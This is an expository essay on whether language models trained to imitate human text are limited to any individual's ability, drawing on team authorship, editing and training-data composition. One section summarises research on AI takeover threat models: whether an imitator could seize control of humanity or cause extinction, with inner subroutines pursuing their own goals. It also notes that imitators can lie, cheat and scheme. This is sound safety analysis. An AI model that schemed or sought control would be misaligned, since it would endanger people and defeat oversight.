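# Collective, edited and slow writing in training text: whether a language model that imitates it is bounded by any individual human

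## The argument that an imitator cannot exceed the people it imitates

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, mostly written by people, such as books, news reports, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, computer code and forum threads. Software splits the documents into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris".

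A common argument holds that because a language model learns by imitating people, it can become as good as they are but no better. Some who make this argument are complaining about how far the method can go, while others see the limit as a reason to feel safe about it. But many documents have several writers, go through editors and reviewers, and take months to finish, so it is not obvious which person, if any, sets the limit.

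### Prediction as imitation

Training repeats one small step many times. The network takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that did come next would have received slightly more probability. This reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Over a whole collection of text, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text.

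To write, the model draws a token from its own prediction, adds it to the text and predicts again. Each token takes one forward pass, a fixed amount of computation, however hard the next word is.

Training a language model to predict text is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce what a demonstrator would do in each situation. The demonstrator is whatever produced the behaviour in the training data. If a car learns to steer from recordings of a driver, the driver is the demonstrator and the movements of the wheel are the actions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) treats both the imitator and the demonstrator as policies, which are rules for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. For a language model, the action is the next token and the situation is the text up to that point. The training objective measures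 only how well the model predicts that token, regardless of whether the text is true, clever or useful.

A model that has had only this training is called a base model. When given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because documents also contain lists of questions. The assistants that people talk to have also had post-training, which usually includes fine-tuning on example conversations and then reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to achieve a goal by trial and error. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive "base policy". Because the systems in use in 2026 also receive reinforcement learning, the question about imitation concerns only what imitation contributes.

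### The limit on ability

The first version of the ceiling argument is about skill. It goes roughly like this:

1. Training pushes the model towards a single target, the probabilities with which the demonstrator would continue each text.
2. A perfect learner hits that target, and its output is then statistically identical to the demonstrator's.
3. A test of ability looks only at output: the chess move, the proof, the diagnosis.
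4. So a perfect learner scores exactly what the demonstrator scores, and an imperfect one has no particular reason to score higher.

There is a proof of something very close to this. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, imagine *k* experts who label the training data, with each expert equally likely to handle any given input. Write *f*ᵢ for the probabilities with which expert *i* gives each answer. A learner with unlimited data that drives the cross-entropy loss as low as it will go ends up with the plain average of the experts:

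*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

Here *x* is the input and *y* the answer. Expected score is linear in these probabilities, so the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. If three writers get 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the questions right, a model that imitates them equally gets 60 per cent on average. This is a lower ceiling than the popular argument claims, because the model scores below its best source.

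The result is solid but holds only under narrow conditions. The model must sample from its unaltered predictions, and most of *Transcendence* is about what happens when it doesn't. The experts must also be equally likely on every input. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that gives some experts more weight than others might escape the limit, but they leave that case for later work.

Safety researchers had stated the same limit informally some years earlier. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training systems to do what their users intend, lists it as a drawback of imitation, since even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. The agenda makes an exception for imitators that reach superhuman performance by carrying out human action sequences faster and more reliably, with the inconsistencies smoothed out. This exception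 is fairly large, because much of what separates an excellent professional from an average one is speed and a low rate of careless mistakes.

A more direct objection is that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives the hypothetical example of doctors writing case notes on a disease that nobody understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later runs a fever, and the doctor records both. Predicting the fever from the first half of the note takes insight that recording it does not, and a model trained to predict such notes ever more accurately would at some point need something like a theory of the disease.

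The example is made up, and it shows only that the training target can require more knowledge than the writer had, not that any real model meets that requirement. (The post claims only that there is "no clear ceiling".) But while the example leaves the logic of the four-step ceiling argument intact, it undermines the assumption that the demonstrator and the writer are the same. The doctor wrote "fever" because the patient had one, so the two of them together produced the text, and a perfect imitator of that pair would know more medicine than the doctor.

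### The limit on conduct

The second version is about behaviour, and says that an imitator will do nothing a human would not do. A system can exceed the limit on ability without exceeding the limit on behaviour, or the reverse. A chess program that beats every grandmaster and stops when its operator tells it to exceeds human ability without doing anything objectionable. A chatbot that answers every message with the same recipe behaves as no person would, though its ability is far below a human's.

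*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* argues that an agent which copies aligned human behaviour well enough should be aligned too, but that its ability would be limited to that of the humans it copies. Partly for this reason, the paper predicts that other methods will outperform imitation in the long run and that imitation will be at best a stepping stone, perhaps by supplying research assistants.

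A theorem also supports the conduct limit. Cohen and Hutter (2021) prove that if an event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, there is an upper bound on its probability when the imitator acts instead. This is useful when the event is a catastrophe. However, the guarantee is for a learner designed to underestimate the probability of each available action and use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for more data. A deployed language model doesn't fit this design because it has no demonstrator to ask.

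The best-known recent statement of the conduct limit, which does not use the theorem, is *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), published in *AI Magazine*. Cohen and Hutter ask whether a very advanced system that learned to imitate humans could cause human extinction. Their basic argument, as given in the preprint, is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and if someone did, very few humans would accept human extinction. A system that took total control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human in both respects, and easy to tell from a real one. Advanced imitation learners will probably imitate well, so they will probably not do this.

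Cohen and Hutter use the argument mainly to shift the burden of proof. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from humans, and they regard that target as safe in itself, so they think anyone who predicts extinction must carefully defend every step of their argument. Most of the paper rebuts six attempts to do this. In most of them, a subroutine inside the imitator takes over its behaviour to pursue its own goals.

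This conclusion does not guarantee good behaviour, because an imitator that stays within what humans do can still lie, cheat and scheme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes building AI without goals of its own, makes this its main complaint about imitation. A language model learns to continue the text of every type of person in its training data, including malicious people, and a prompt can make it imitate any of them. Cohen and Hutter could accept all of this, because they claim only that causing extinction is outside the range of what humans do.

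Their two premises also make different kinds of claims. One, that very few people would accept extinction, is about what people want. The other, that nobody has ever gained total control, is about what people have managed to do, and many have wanted more control than they got. The conduct argument therefore depends partly on the limit on ability. This dependence is explicit in one of the six rebuttals. It answers the objection, which Cohen and Hutter draw from a piece of fiction by Gwern Branwen, that a model might take itself to be a character in a story about a superintelligence and play the part to the end. They reply that a human author can write that the character conquers the world but cannot write a plan that would work, because humans are unable to produce such plans. The reply is persuasive as long as the imitator can do no more than the author could.

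### The one person in the picture

Writers who defend a ceiling place it at different levels. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the level of the "human(s)" in the training data. It also argues that a model which predicts people, including people in circumstances that never arose, could go beyond everyone in its training data, though never beyond "any conceivable human". Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, set the limit at what humanity as a whole understands. They argue that new theorems and technologies lie beyond this limit and that existing human data cannot contain them. A system could remain below that last ceiling and still outdo every living person in every field.

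The safety argument, by contrast, seems to need the imitator's ability to be capped near that of an individual human, whom its proponents describe as someone typing at a keyboard. When Cohen and Hutter explain what the training data records, their example is "what word does the human write next", given the human's previous words. To show why a story about conquest is harmless, they ask the reader to imagine opening a blank document and typing one, though they mention in passing that authors can agonise for hours over a paper's wording. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a forum post, goes further and describes the hoped-for result as "a faithful simulation of a human", which could then be run faster as hardware improves. In each case, one person writes in real time, one word after another, and the text records that person's behaviour.

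This is close to the truth for a chat message. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objects that developers train a model on almost all sources of written text, not on a single human. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that language models show capabilities "beyond the scope of any one person". Both points concern how many different people wrote the training text. But even a single document can depart from that picture in three ways, and Cohen and Hutter's own paper illustrates all of them.

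A text can have several contributors. Cohen and Hutter's paper, for example, has one author at the University of California, Berkeley, and one at Google DeepMind, and the six arguments it rebuts come from other people. Cohen and Hutter rewrote all six, some of which had been scattered over many pages with gaps to fill. When a model continues a paragraph written this way, it is unclear whose next word it is predicting.

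Another is editing. The preprint's acknowledgments list four researchers who commented on it, including Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, whose arguments it argues against. The abstract also changed. In the preprint, it opens with the disagreement among experts about extinction risk and mentions regulators and innovators. The abstract listed with the published version omits all of this and names the six arguments instead. The final text shows none of this editing to a reader or to a model trained on it.

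The third is time. Grilo (2024) linked to the preprint of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on 30 April 2024, in a forum post with the same title. The journal version is dated 21 November 2025, almost nineteen months later. Much of that time was presumably spent waiting, and the dates don't show how many hours went into revision. Still, the authors could return to any sentence after a week, or after an argument with a critic, and change it, whereas a language model that imitates the result gets one forward pass for each token.

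## How published text is made: teams, editors and time

Language models train on text that ranges from forum comments, which one person usually writes quickly, to research papers, which usually have several authors, change under review and take months to finish. The writing process is easiest to measure for research papers and Wikipedia articles, because papers name their authors and often exist in several versions, and Wikipedia keeps a history of its edits.

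### Several contributors

Papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, averaged 1.89 authors before 1975, 4.11 from 2000 to 2004, and 6.38 from 2020 to 2023, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Number of Authors per MEDLINE®/PubMed® Citation*. Some of the older figures are slightly low because indexers recorded at most ten authors per paper from late 1983 and at most 25 from 1996, before dropping the limit in 2000. These limits can't explain the trend, since the average kept rising just as steadily after 2000.

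A few enormous collaborations pull these averages up (one paper in PubMed has 5,154 authors), so the median better describes the ordinary paper. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) reports that, in a sample combining several fields, the mean rose from about four authors to about eight between 1991 and 2024, while the median rose only from three to five. By the end of the period, a quarter of papers still had three authors or fewer.

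The number of authors also depends heavily on the discipline. *Team size matters* (2014) found that in 2011, papers with four to ten authors made up more than half of all papers in the natural and medical sciences, while the most common number of authors in the social sciences and humanities was still one. A model that learns to write like a philosopher is therefore much more likely to be imitating individuals than one that learns to write like an oncologist.

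A list of authors is only a rough count of the people behind a text. It can include people who did nothing to earn a place on it. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* is about this practice, and if it has become more common, some of the growth in author lists does not reflect more contributors. The list also leaves people out, such as colleagues who comment on a draft. Many genuine co-authors ran the experiment or analysed the data but never wrote a sentence, and they still count for the ceiling argument. If only one of a paper's six authors knew how to make a measurement it reports, the text contains something the other five could not have written on their own, whoever typed it.

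The trend towards teams has recently reversed on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before journal review. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, found that the share of papers with a single author fell every year from 20.6 per cent in 2015 to 10.9 per cent in 2024. It then rose to 11.2 per cent in 2025 and reached 17.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11.1 per cent in the same quarter a year earlier. The share rose in all eight of the site's subject areas, so the increase doesn't come from a shift towards subjects where people tend to work alone.

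Alsudais suspects that researchers now use AI tools for the drafting, language help and analysis that co-authors used to provide, but did not test this explanation. If it is right, a language model did work on these papers that a co-author would once have done, and later models that train on them will partly be imitating an earlier model.

By some counts, Wikipedia is the extreme case of collective writing. *Teams without teams* (2026) analysed 52,437 articles on medicine in the English edition and, after removing the work of automated accounts, counted 10.4 million edits, or about 199 per article. But around two-thirds of the nearly two million editors made a single edit, and more than 90 per cent made five or fewer. Many articles depend on a fairly small group of people who keep coming back, so while hundreds of people may have edited an article, the number who shaped it is often closer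 to the size of a research team.

The best Wikipedia articles have more editors than most. *Value production in a collaborative environment* (2012) found that most articles have only a few editors, but that the 3,122 "featured" articles, which Wikipedia's editors chose as the best, all had at least five and most commonly about 22. *Assessing the Value of Coooperation in Wikipedia* [sic] reports a strong correlation between an article's quality and both its number of edits and its number of distinct editors. More editors may not be the reason these articles are better. Popular subjects attract both more editors and more careful ones, a problem the latter paper raises about earlier research, and articles get extra edits when somebody wants them featured.

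Software varies even more. A public code repository can hold one student's homework or a program that hundreds of people have worked on for decades, and a model is trained on the resulting files in both cases. The compiler also acts as an unusual editor, since it rejects a program with a syntax error no matter how many people wrote it.

### What editors and reviewers change

Academic publishers say that they improve papers by copy-editing them and in other ways. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) tested this by comparing preprints, which authors post themselves, with the commercially published versions of the same papers, using five measures of text similarity. It found no significant difference overall for papers from arXiv. The difference was slightly larger for papers from bioRxiv, a similar site for biology, perhaps because the disciplines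 format and copy-edit papers differently. In about a tenth of the pairs, the preprint was posted after the journal version and so may already have included the journal's changes, but these pairs are too few to account for the result.

*A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* summarizes several other comparisons and also concludes that a paper's main content and findings usually change little between preprint and journal.

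Papers written in a hurry seem to change more. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* looked at 139 studies that existed in more than one version, either as successive preprints or as a preprint and a journal article. The results changed in 30 per cent of them and the conclusion in the abstract in 24 per cent. In 21 per cent the change was substantial, meaning that the estimated effect moved by at least a tenth or the p-value (which indicates how surprising the data would be if the treatment did nothing) crossed the usual threshold of 0.05. In a third of the comparisons where results changed, the sample size had changed too, which suggests that those changes came from new data rather than from a reviewer catching a mistake.

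Early preprints on the 2022 mpox outbreak also changed before they were published. *An evaluation of the preprints* followed 60 of them to publication and found that 73 per cent changed some aspect of their methods and 42 per cent highlighted different results in the abstract. Authors added results more often than they removed them. Of the 36 studies that described a statistical analysis, 15 changed it.

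These findings look so different from the arXiv comparison partly because they measure different things. If a reviewer makes an author change "reduced mortality" to "did not reduce mortality", the wording of the paper stays almost the same, but a reader who relies on it will do the opposite. Peer review can therefore greatly affect the accuracy of a text while changing few of its words. For papers outside an emergency, however, the evidence is that it usually changes neither the accuracy nor the wording very much, so journals can't support the claim that models learn from heavily edited scientific prose.

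Authors have usually rewritten a paper many times, and argued over it with each other, before they post it as a preprint. None of the comparisons above can detect this, because they start from the posted version. The main datasets of revisions have the same limitation. *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing* (2014) took the papers that researchers submitted to arXiv in 2011, found about 23,000 whose first and last versions differed, and matched the versions sentence by sentence. Later datasets such as arXivEdits also track revisions in scientific papers, down to individual words. For journalism, *NewsEdits* (2021) draws on the work of internet activists who watch the web addresses of news articles and download every new version. It records only changes between published versions, so it misses whatever an editor did to a story before it first went online.

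Revision datasets show some of what editing involves. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that editors improved scientific abstracts mostly by replacing words and cutting. *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) covers a different job, responding to reviewers. It links reviewers' comments on computer science papers to the specific edits that the authors made in response. The researchers also had GPT-4, then a leading language model, write edits in response to the comments. Its edits often did well on the surface, but they stuck too closely to the wording of the comments and had less technical detail than the authors' own.

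GPT-4's limited ability surely explains part of that gap, and newer models would do better. But the authors had also done the research, an advantage that no amount of ability replaces. If a reviewer asked how they had chosen a setting in an experiment, they could remember, look it up, or run the experiment again. Answering such questions adds information to the final text that nobody could have deduced from the earlier version.

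### Months of work behind a few pages

To see what happens before the preprint, somebody has to record writers at work. Most studies that log keystrokes cover short tasks, such as half an hour spent on a research plan. Le, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ScholaWrite*, instead followed five computer science papers for up to four months, until the authors posted them as preprints. Ten graduate students installed a browser extension that recorded what they did in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. The result was 61,504 writing actions, with the following totals (the last column is simple division):

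| Paper | Authors recorded, of all authors | Words added | Words deleted | Deleted per 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 3 | 17,387 | 11,739 | 68 |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 23,835 | 15,158 | 64 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 7,779 | 2,308 | 30 |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 12,448 | 7,621 | 61 |
| 5 | 9 of 18 | 57,511 | 25,853 | 45 |

The students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000, or 53 for every 100 added. Some of these deletions are trivial, because a writer who moves a sentence or corrects a typo may delete words and then add nearly the same ones. But the recordings cover at most half of each paper's authors, so they presumably miss much of what supervisors and other colleagues deleted. The figure is rough, but it shows that many of the words typed into these drafts did not stay there.

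The students also moved back and forth between producing text, planning and revising. Le and colleagues labelled every action with one of 15 intentions, such as producing text, generating ideas or improving clarity. Producing text accounted for 57 per cent of the actions, the seven kinds of revision together for about a quarter, and planning for about a tenth. Students produced text for only about two minutes on average before switching to something else, and 57 per cent of working sessions mixed three or more intentions.

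Drafting and polishing also overlapped. Le and colleagues compared the first and last thirds of each project's duration and found about as many stretches of new text late (227) as early (221), while stretches of revision for clarity more than doubled, from 43 to 99. Near the deadline, the students were still writing new sentences, when they already had most of the paper in front of them. The first paragraph of a finished paper may be among the last parts written, and its author may have known results that the reader reaches ten pages later.

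Five papers by graduate students in one field are a small sample. As Le and colleagues point out, Overleaf also records only part of the work, since many researchers outline elsewhere or work out their ideas away from the computer. Leaving out these stages makes writing look quicker and tidier than it is.

Writing is a minor part of the effort behind some documents, such as systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a medical question. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* describes how a team searches databases, removes duplicates, screens titles and abstracts, obtains and screens the full papers, groups reports of the same study, extracts the data and combines them before writing the report.

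Teams that write systematic reviews underestimate how long the work takes. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* found that teams reviewing animal studies expected to need a median of 6.8 months, but took 11.5 months to submit to a journal and 16.2 months to publish. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* collects older figures, which vary with the start and end points used. The median time from literature search to publication was 14 months in a 2008 study and 8 months in a 2013 study. Reviews for Cochrane, a large organisation that relies mostly on volunteers, took a median of 2.4 years from the published plan to the finished review.

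These are all calendar times, and a volunteer who spends two evenings a month on a review for two years has done far less than two years of work. The hours are also spread very unevenly over the words. "We included 31 studies" takes a few seconds to type and may report the result of weeks of screening, but a model uses one forward pass for "31", as it does for any other token.

### How much of a training corpus is like this

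Whether this matters for a language model depends on how much of its training text was made this way. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents its data in unusual detail and describes its types of sources as largely the same as those of other open models. The developers collected a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens, then drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion from it, repeating some documents and leaving out others. The table compares the pool and the mix. The shares of the pool and the last column were calculated from the report's token counts.

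| Source | Share of the pool | Share of the training mix | Tokens in the mix per token in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Web pages on mathematics | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Academic documents, arXiv papers and the encyclopedic sources make up 14.5 per cent of the tokens in the training mix, or 21 per cent with code. The arXiv papers date from before April 2023, when single authorship was still declining, so they come from a period when team authorship was at or near its peak.

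One token in seven is a reasonable first estimate of the share of text that a team wrote and revised over months. It could be too high, because the academic PDFs probably include lecture slides, student theses and reports as well as journal articles, and some of the articles have only one author. The developers' crawler concentrated on academic websites and paper repositories, but it collected enough other material that the developers had to filter out private documents. The estimate could also be too low, because the 76 per cent from the general web includes newspapers, magazines, government guidance, product manuals and the websites of museums and hospitals, and editors worked on much of this text.

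*Olmo 3* does not report how much of the web text is of that kind. The developers sorted web pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology, but not by format, so a forum thread and a newspaper investigation about the same vaccines fall into the same category. The casual text that one person wrote in one go is somewhere in that 76 per cent, and it could easily make up more of the corpus than all the research papers together.

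However, developers filter web text before training a model on it, and this changes the balance. Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed 84.6 per cent of these, including spam, adult content, and pages that were very short, very long, full of symbols or repeated phrases, or not in English. Removing copies then cut the remaining 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion. None of these steps checks whether a text was edited, so a rambling blog post in plain English gets through as easily as a magazine article.

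The next step does depend on how a page reads. A classifier, a small program that learns from examples to sort text, gave every page a quality score. Its examples of good text came from four collections of questions, instructions and conversations, rather than from books or encyclopedia articles. One of these, ELI5, consists of explanations that people posted in a Reddit forum for simple answers to difficult questions, and two others contain conversations with chatbots. For bad text, the developers used a sample of ordinary web pages. A page therefore scores well if it resembles a helpful explanation. Careful editing often produces such pages, but a knowledgeable person answering a stranger's question in ten minutes often does too.

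Repetition makes the score count for more. The developers split each topic into 20 tiers of quality and set how many times the model would see each tier, up to a maximum of seven. In an example that the report gives, they discard the lowest 40 per cent of the text and repeat the top 5 per cent seven times. Suppose a topic has 100 tokens, and suppose for simplicity that everything between these two groups appears once. The top five tokens become 35, the middle 55 stay as they are, and the top twentieth of the text now supplies 35 of the 90 tokens that the model sees, or 39 per cent. (In practice the repetition rises gradually with quality.)

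The developers chose the balance of topics by experiment. They trained many very small models on different mixtures, used the results to predict how other mixtures would perform on benchmark tasks, and chose the mixture with the best predicted performance. This shifted the web text strongly towards science, mathematics and software. The same procedure set the shares of the other sources, which is why the model is trained on three times as much code as the pool contains and more than twice as much arXiv text.

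Filtering and repetition clearly raise the share of code and scientific papers. They plausibly also raise the share of edited prose on the general web, but this is much less certain given what the classifier was trained on. The expectation fails for reference works, because Olmo 3 was trained on less of Wikipedia than the pool contained. Even at the maximum of seven repetitions, encyclopedic sources would have been less than half a per cent of the mix. Wikipedia is too small to make up much of a corpus this size, however many people have worked on it.

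A growing part of the training text has no human writer. After the main training stage, the developers trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen particular skills, and about 58 per cent of these came from sources that the report labels synthetic. Some of these sources are machine rewrites of human text. For one set, which makes up 5.9 per cent of the 100 billion tokens, the developers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turn posts and comments from Reddit forums on academic subjects into multiple-choice questions.

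## Who or what the model is imitating

The network receives a product review, a paper with eighteen authors and a quiz question written by another model all as sequences of tokens to predict. It has no access to the people, drafts or experiments behind them. Probability theory gives an exact rule for predicting a text whose history is hidden, and we can use that rule to check whether any particular person, team or institution would have written what the model learns to write.

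### Predicting a text with a hidden history

Let *z* stand for the hidden facts behind a document: who wrote it, what they knew, which sources and tools they used, and what they drafted and threw away. Let *x*ₜ be the token at position *t*. The best prediction of that token from the earlier ones is

*p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁…*x*ₜ₋₁) = Σ_z *p*(*z* | *x*₁…*x*ₜ₋₁) × *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁…*x*ₜ₋₁, *z*)

On the right, *p*(*z* | *x*₁…*x*ₜ₋₁) is the probability that the document has the history *z*, given the text so far. The formula multiplies this by the probability that *x*ₜ would come next if *z* were the history, then sums over all possible histories. The prediction is therefore an average that gives more weight to more probable histories.

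These weights change as the text goes on. By Bayes' rule, a history's weight is proportional to how common it is in the training data times how probable it made the text so far. After the title, a chemistry paper could have come from thousands of laboratories, but after three pages on one unusual catalyst, only a few are still plausible. Developers also influence the weights, as when Olmo 3's developers repeated their highest-scoring web pages and so made the histories behind those pages more common.

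Cross-entropy training pushes a model towards this average. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) note that predicting this way is optimal on average under the logarithmic loss. According to a proof in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a model needs enough data, a sufficiently expressive network and effective optimisation to reach the average. Real models meet these conditions only to a degree.

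The formula is true for any choice of *z*, whether *z* is the author's name, the contents of every draft or the state of the whole planet, and every choice gives the same prediction. *z* can even be left out. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes two ways to model a story set in a bar. In one, a hidden context affects every later word, and in the other, the word "bar" directly affects words that come much later. The mathematics therefore can't show that a network contains a model of an author, or of anything else. It does specify the prediction target, which is how finished documents continue.

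### A chemist, a statistician and an editor

Suppose a chemist and a statistician write a paper about a new catalyst, and an editor shortens it. The model is given the text up to "In our experiments, the new catalyst" and must predict the next word.

Writing alone, the chemist would usually say that the catalyst "dramatically raised the yield", and the statistician would usually say that it "was associated with a higher yield". In their joint paper, the chemist writes the first draft and the statistician checks it. If the result is clear, the statistician leaves the sentence alone and the editor cuts "dramatically", leaving "raised the yield". If the result is unclear, the statistician rewrites the sentence with a long qualification, and the editor shortens it to "may raise the yield".

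To keep the arithmetic short, let *z* record only whether the result was clear, and suppose that it is clear in half of all such papers. The authors have already written in the methods section that they ran each reaction three times. Suppose this sentence appears in 20 per cent of papers with clear results and 60 per cent of those with unclear ones. The weights are then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for a clear result and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for an unclear one, or 25 and 75 per cent when scaled to add up to one. A clear result always leads to "raised" and an unclear one to "may", so the probability of "raised" is 25 per cent and that of "may" is 75 per cent.

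| Next word | Chemist alone | Statistician alone | Editor alone | Finished paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dramatically" | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "was" | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| "raised" | 20% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| "may" | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |

(The editor writes concisely but knows nothing about the results and can't tell what three repetitions imply, hence the even split.)

The last column matches none of the three people, nor any weighted average of them. It gives "dramatically" and "was" zero probability, but any weight on the chemist would give the first some probability, and any weight on the statistician would do the same for the second. All the weight would have to go on the editor, whose probabilities don't match the column. The proof by Zhang and colleagues that a model cannot beat its best source covers averages of this kind, with one expert supplying each answer, but not a sentence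 that three people made by changing each other's work.

Although the editor typed "may", the model isn't quite imitating the editor, because the two work from different text. The editor was looking at the statistician's full sentence, including the qualification, while the model has only the finished words that come before "may". Given only those words, the editor would have written "may" only half the time.

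### One author at a time

The numbers are invented, and much of a corpus is simpler than that example. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the best case that a model imitates the individual writer. He argues that people write to achieve goals, and that a model can better predict the rest of a document if it infers what sort of person wrote it. His main illustration is a toy encyclopedia written by a committee with three types of author. Some believe one set of propositions, A, some believe another set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions.

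Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without author labels. About a third of the articles that the network then produced were consistent with one type of author, A, and another third with a second type, B. A linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state after five propositions. When Andreas set that state to its average for A authors, the network produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, but it could continue an article in the manner of the type of author who had started it.

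Andreas describes a similar result with real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one unit that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The unit predicted this with 92 per cent accuracy, although the network had never seen the star ratings. Changing the unit's value changed the tone of the reviews that the network wrote.

A review usually has one author. Andreas also gave each article in his toy encyclopedia a single author, although a committee wrote the encyclopedia as a whole. Suppose instead that nobody believed both sets of propositions, A and B, and that a third of the articles were each written by an A author and a B author drawing from their combined list. The training data would have exactly the same statistics, and so would the output of a well-trained network. The network would still represent an author who believes everything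 in A and B, even though no such person would exist.

In the encyclopedia, this imaginary author is confused. But if one set is what a chemist knows and the other is what a statistician knows, the imaginary author knows more than either of them. So even if a model always represents a text as having one author, that author can be more capable than any of the people who wrote it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives another reason to doubt that a model represents only an author. What people write depends on their surroundings, so predicting what someone writes requires representing those surroundings to some extent. The paper predicts that capable models will represent the writer's immediate environment in some detail and distant events only roughly, since distant events help less in predicting the next token.

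Some evidence also suggests that models are poor at imitating a particular person. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that when models try to write as a given author, each keeps a recognisable style that differs from those of the human writers and other models. Some came close to an author by copying sentences from the sample texts rather than imitating the writing. If the models also had post-training, which can give a model a house style, this is only weak evidence about training on text alone. It is still evidence against the idea that the systems people use are faithful copies of individuals.

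### The best author, and the team

A prompt can favour some writers over others, so perhaps it can make the model imitate the best one. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out when such selection succeeds. In their theory, each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the pattern of a short biography, in which a nationality follows a name. Suppose a prompt gives Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. Each example adds weight to the biography concept, and under certain conditions the weight on every other concept shrinks towards zero as the examples accumulate. Only one term in the sum over *z* then matters, and the model answers "Polish".

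The proof by Xie and colleagues requires the prompt's concept to be among those that generated the training data. If the concept were "written by the best chemist in the corpus", a long enough prompt could in principle make the model continue as that chemist. This is probably the most favourable reading of the claim that the best individual sets the limit. But if the best chemist published only with co-authors, the corpus has no documents by that chemist alone, and the closest match is a paper by the chemist's team.

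For such papers, the smallest demonstrator that gives the right probabilities is the whole team, because the text reflects the statistician's corrections and the editor's cuts, made over months. Even a model that perfectly learned the distribution of the team's papers might be much worse than the team, because the team used information the model had no access to.

Ortega and colleagues show this with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices but can't see what the expert was told, so its best prediction is that the expert opens each box half the time. When the model plays, it also opens each box half the time, and finds the frog in half its games. Someone who saw only a list of which boxes each had opened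 could not tell the model from the expert, even though the expert always finds the prize.

This undermines the argument that a perfect imitator scores exactly what its demonstrator scores, because identical output gives identical scores only if both have the same information. When they don't, a perfect imitator can do far worse. A model that writes "We included 31 studies" without having searched for any is like the player who opens a box at random.

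The model also wrongly treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. In the records, the expert always opened the box with the prize, so once the model has opened a box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They propose treating the model's choices as interventions, so that the model can learn from the effects of a choice but doesn't take the choice itself as evidence about what was already true. After choosing at random, the player should still think the prize equally likely to be in either box.

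### All the writers, or their culture

The model could also be imitating the whole population of writers, since a corpus has millions of them. In Andreas's general account, each text comes from a person drawn from a population, who forms an intention and writes, and the model learns a smoothed version of all their writing. This explains why one model can continue a sermon, a lawsuit or a recipe. It also gives a simple argument against an individual limit. Human experts specialise, so a system that matched each of them in their own field would know far more than any one of them. This argument doesn't settle whether pooling can also beat the experts in their own fields. But "the population" still suggests separate people who take turns, and the catalyst paper shows that this leaves out how they change each other's text.

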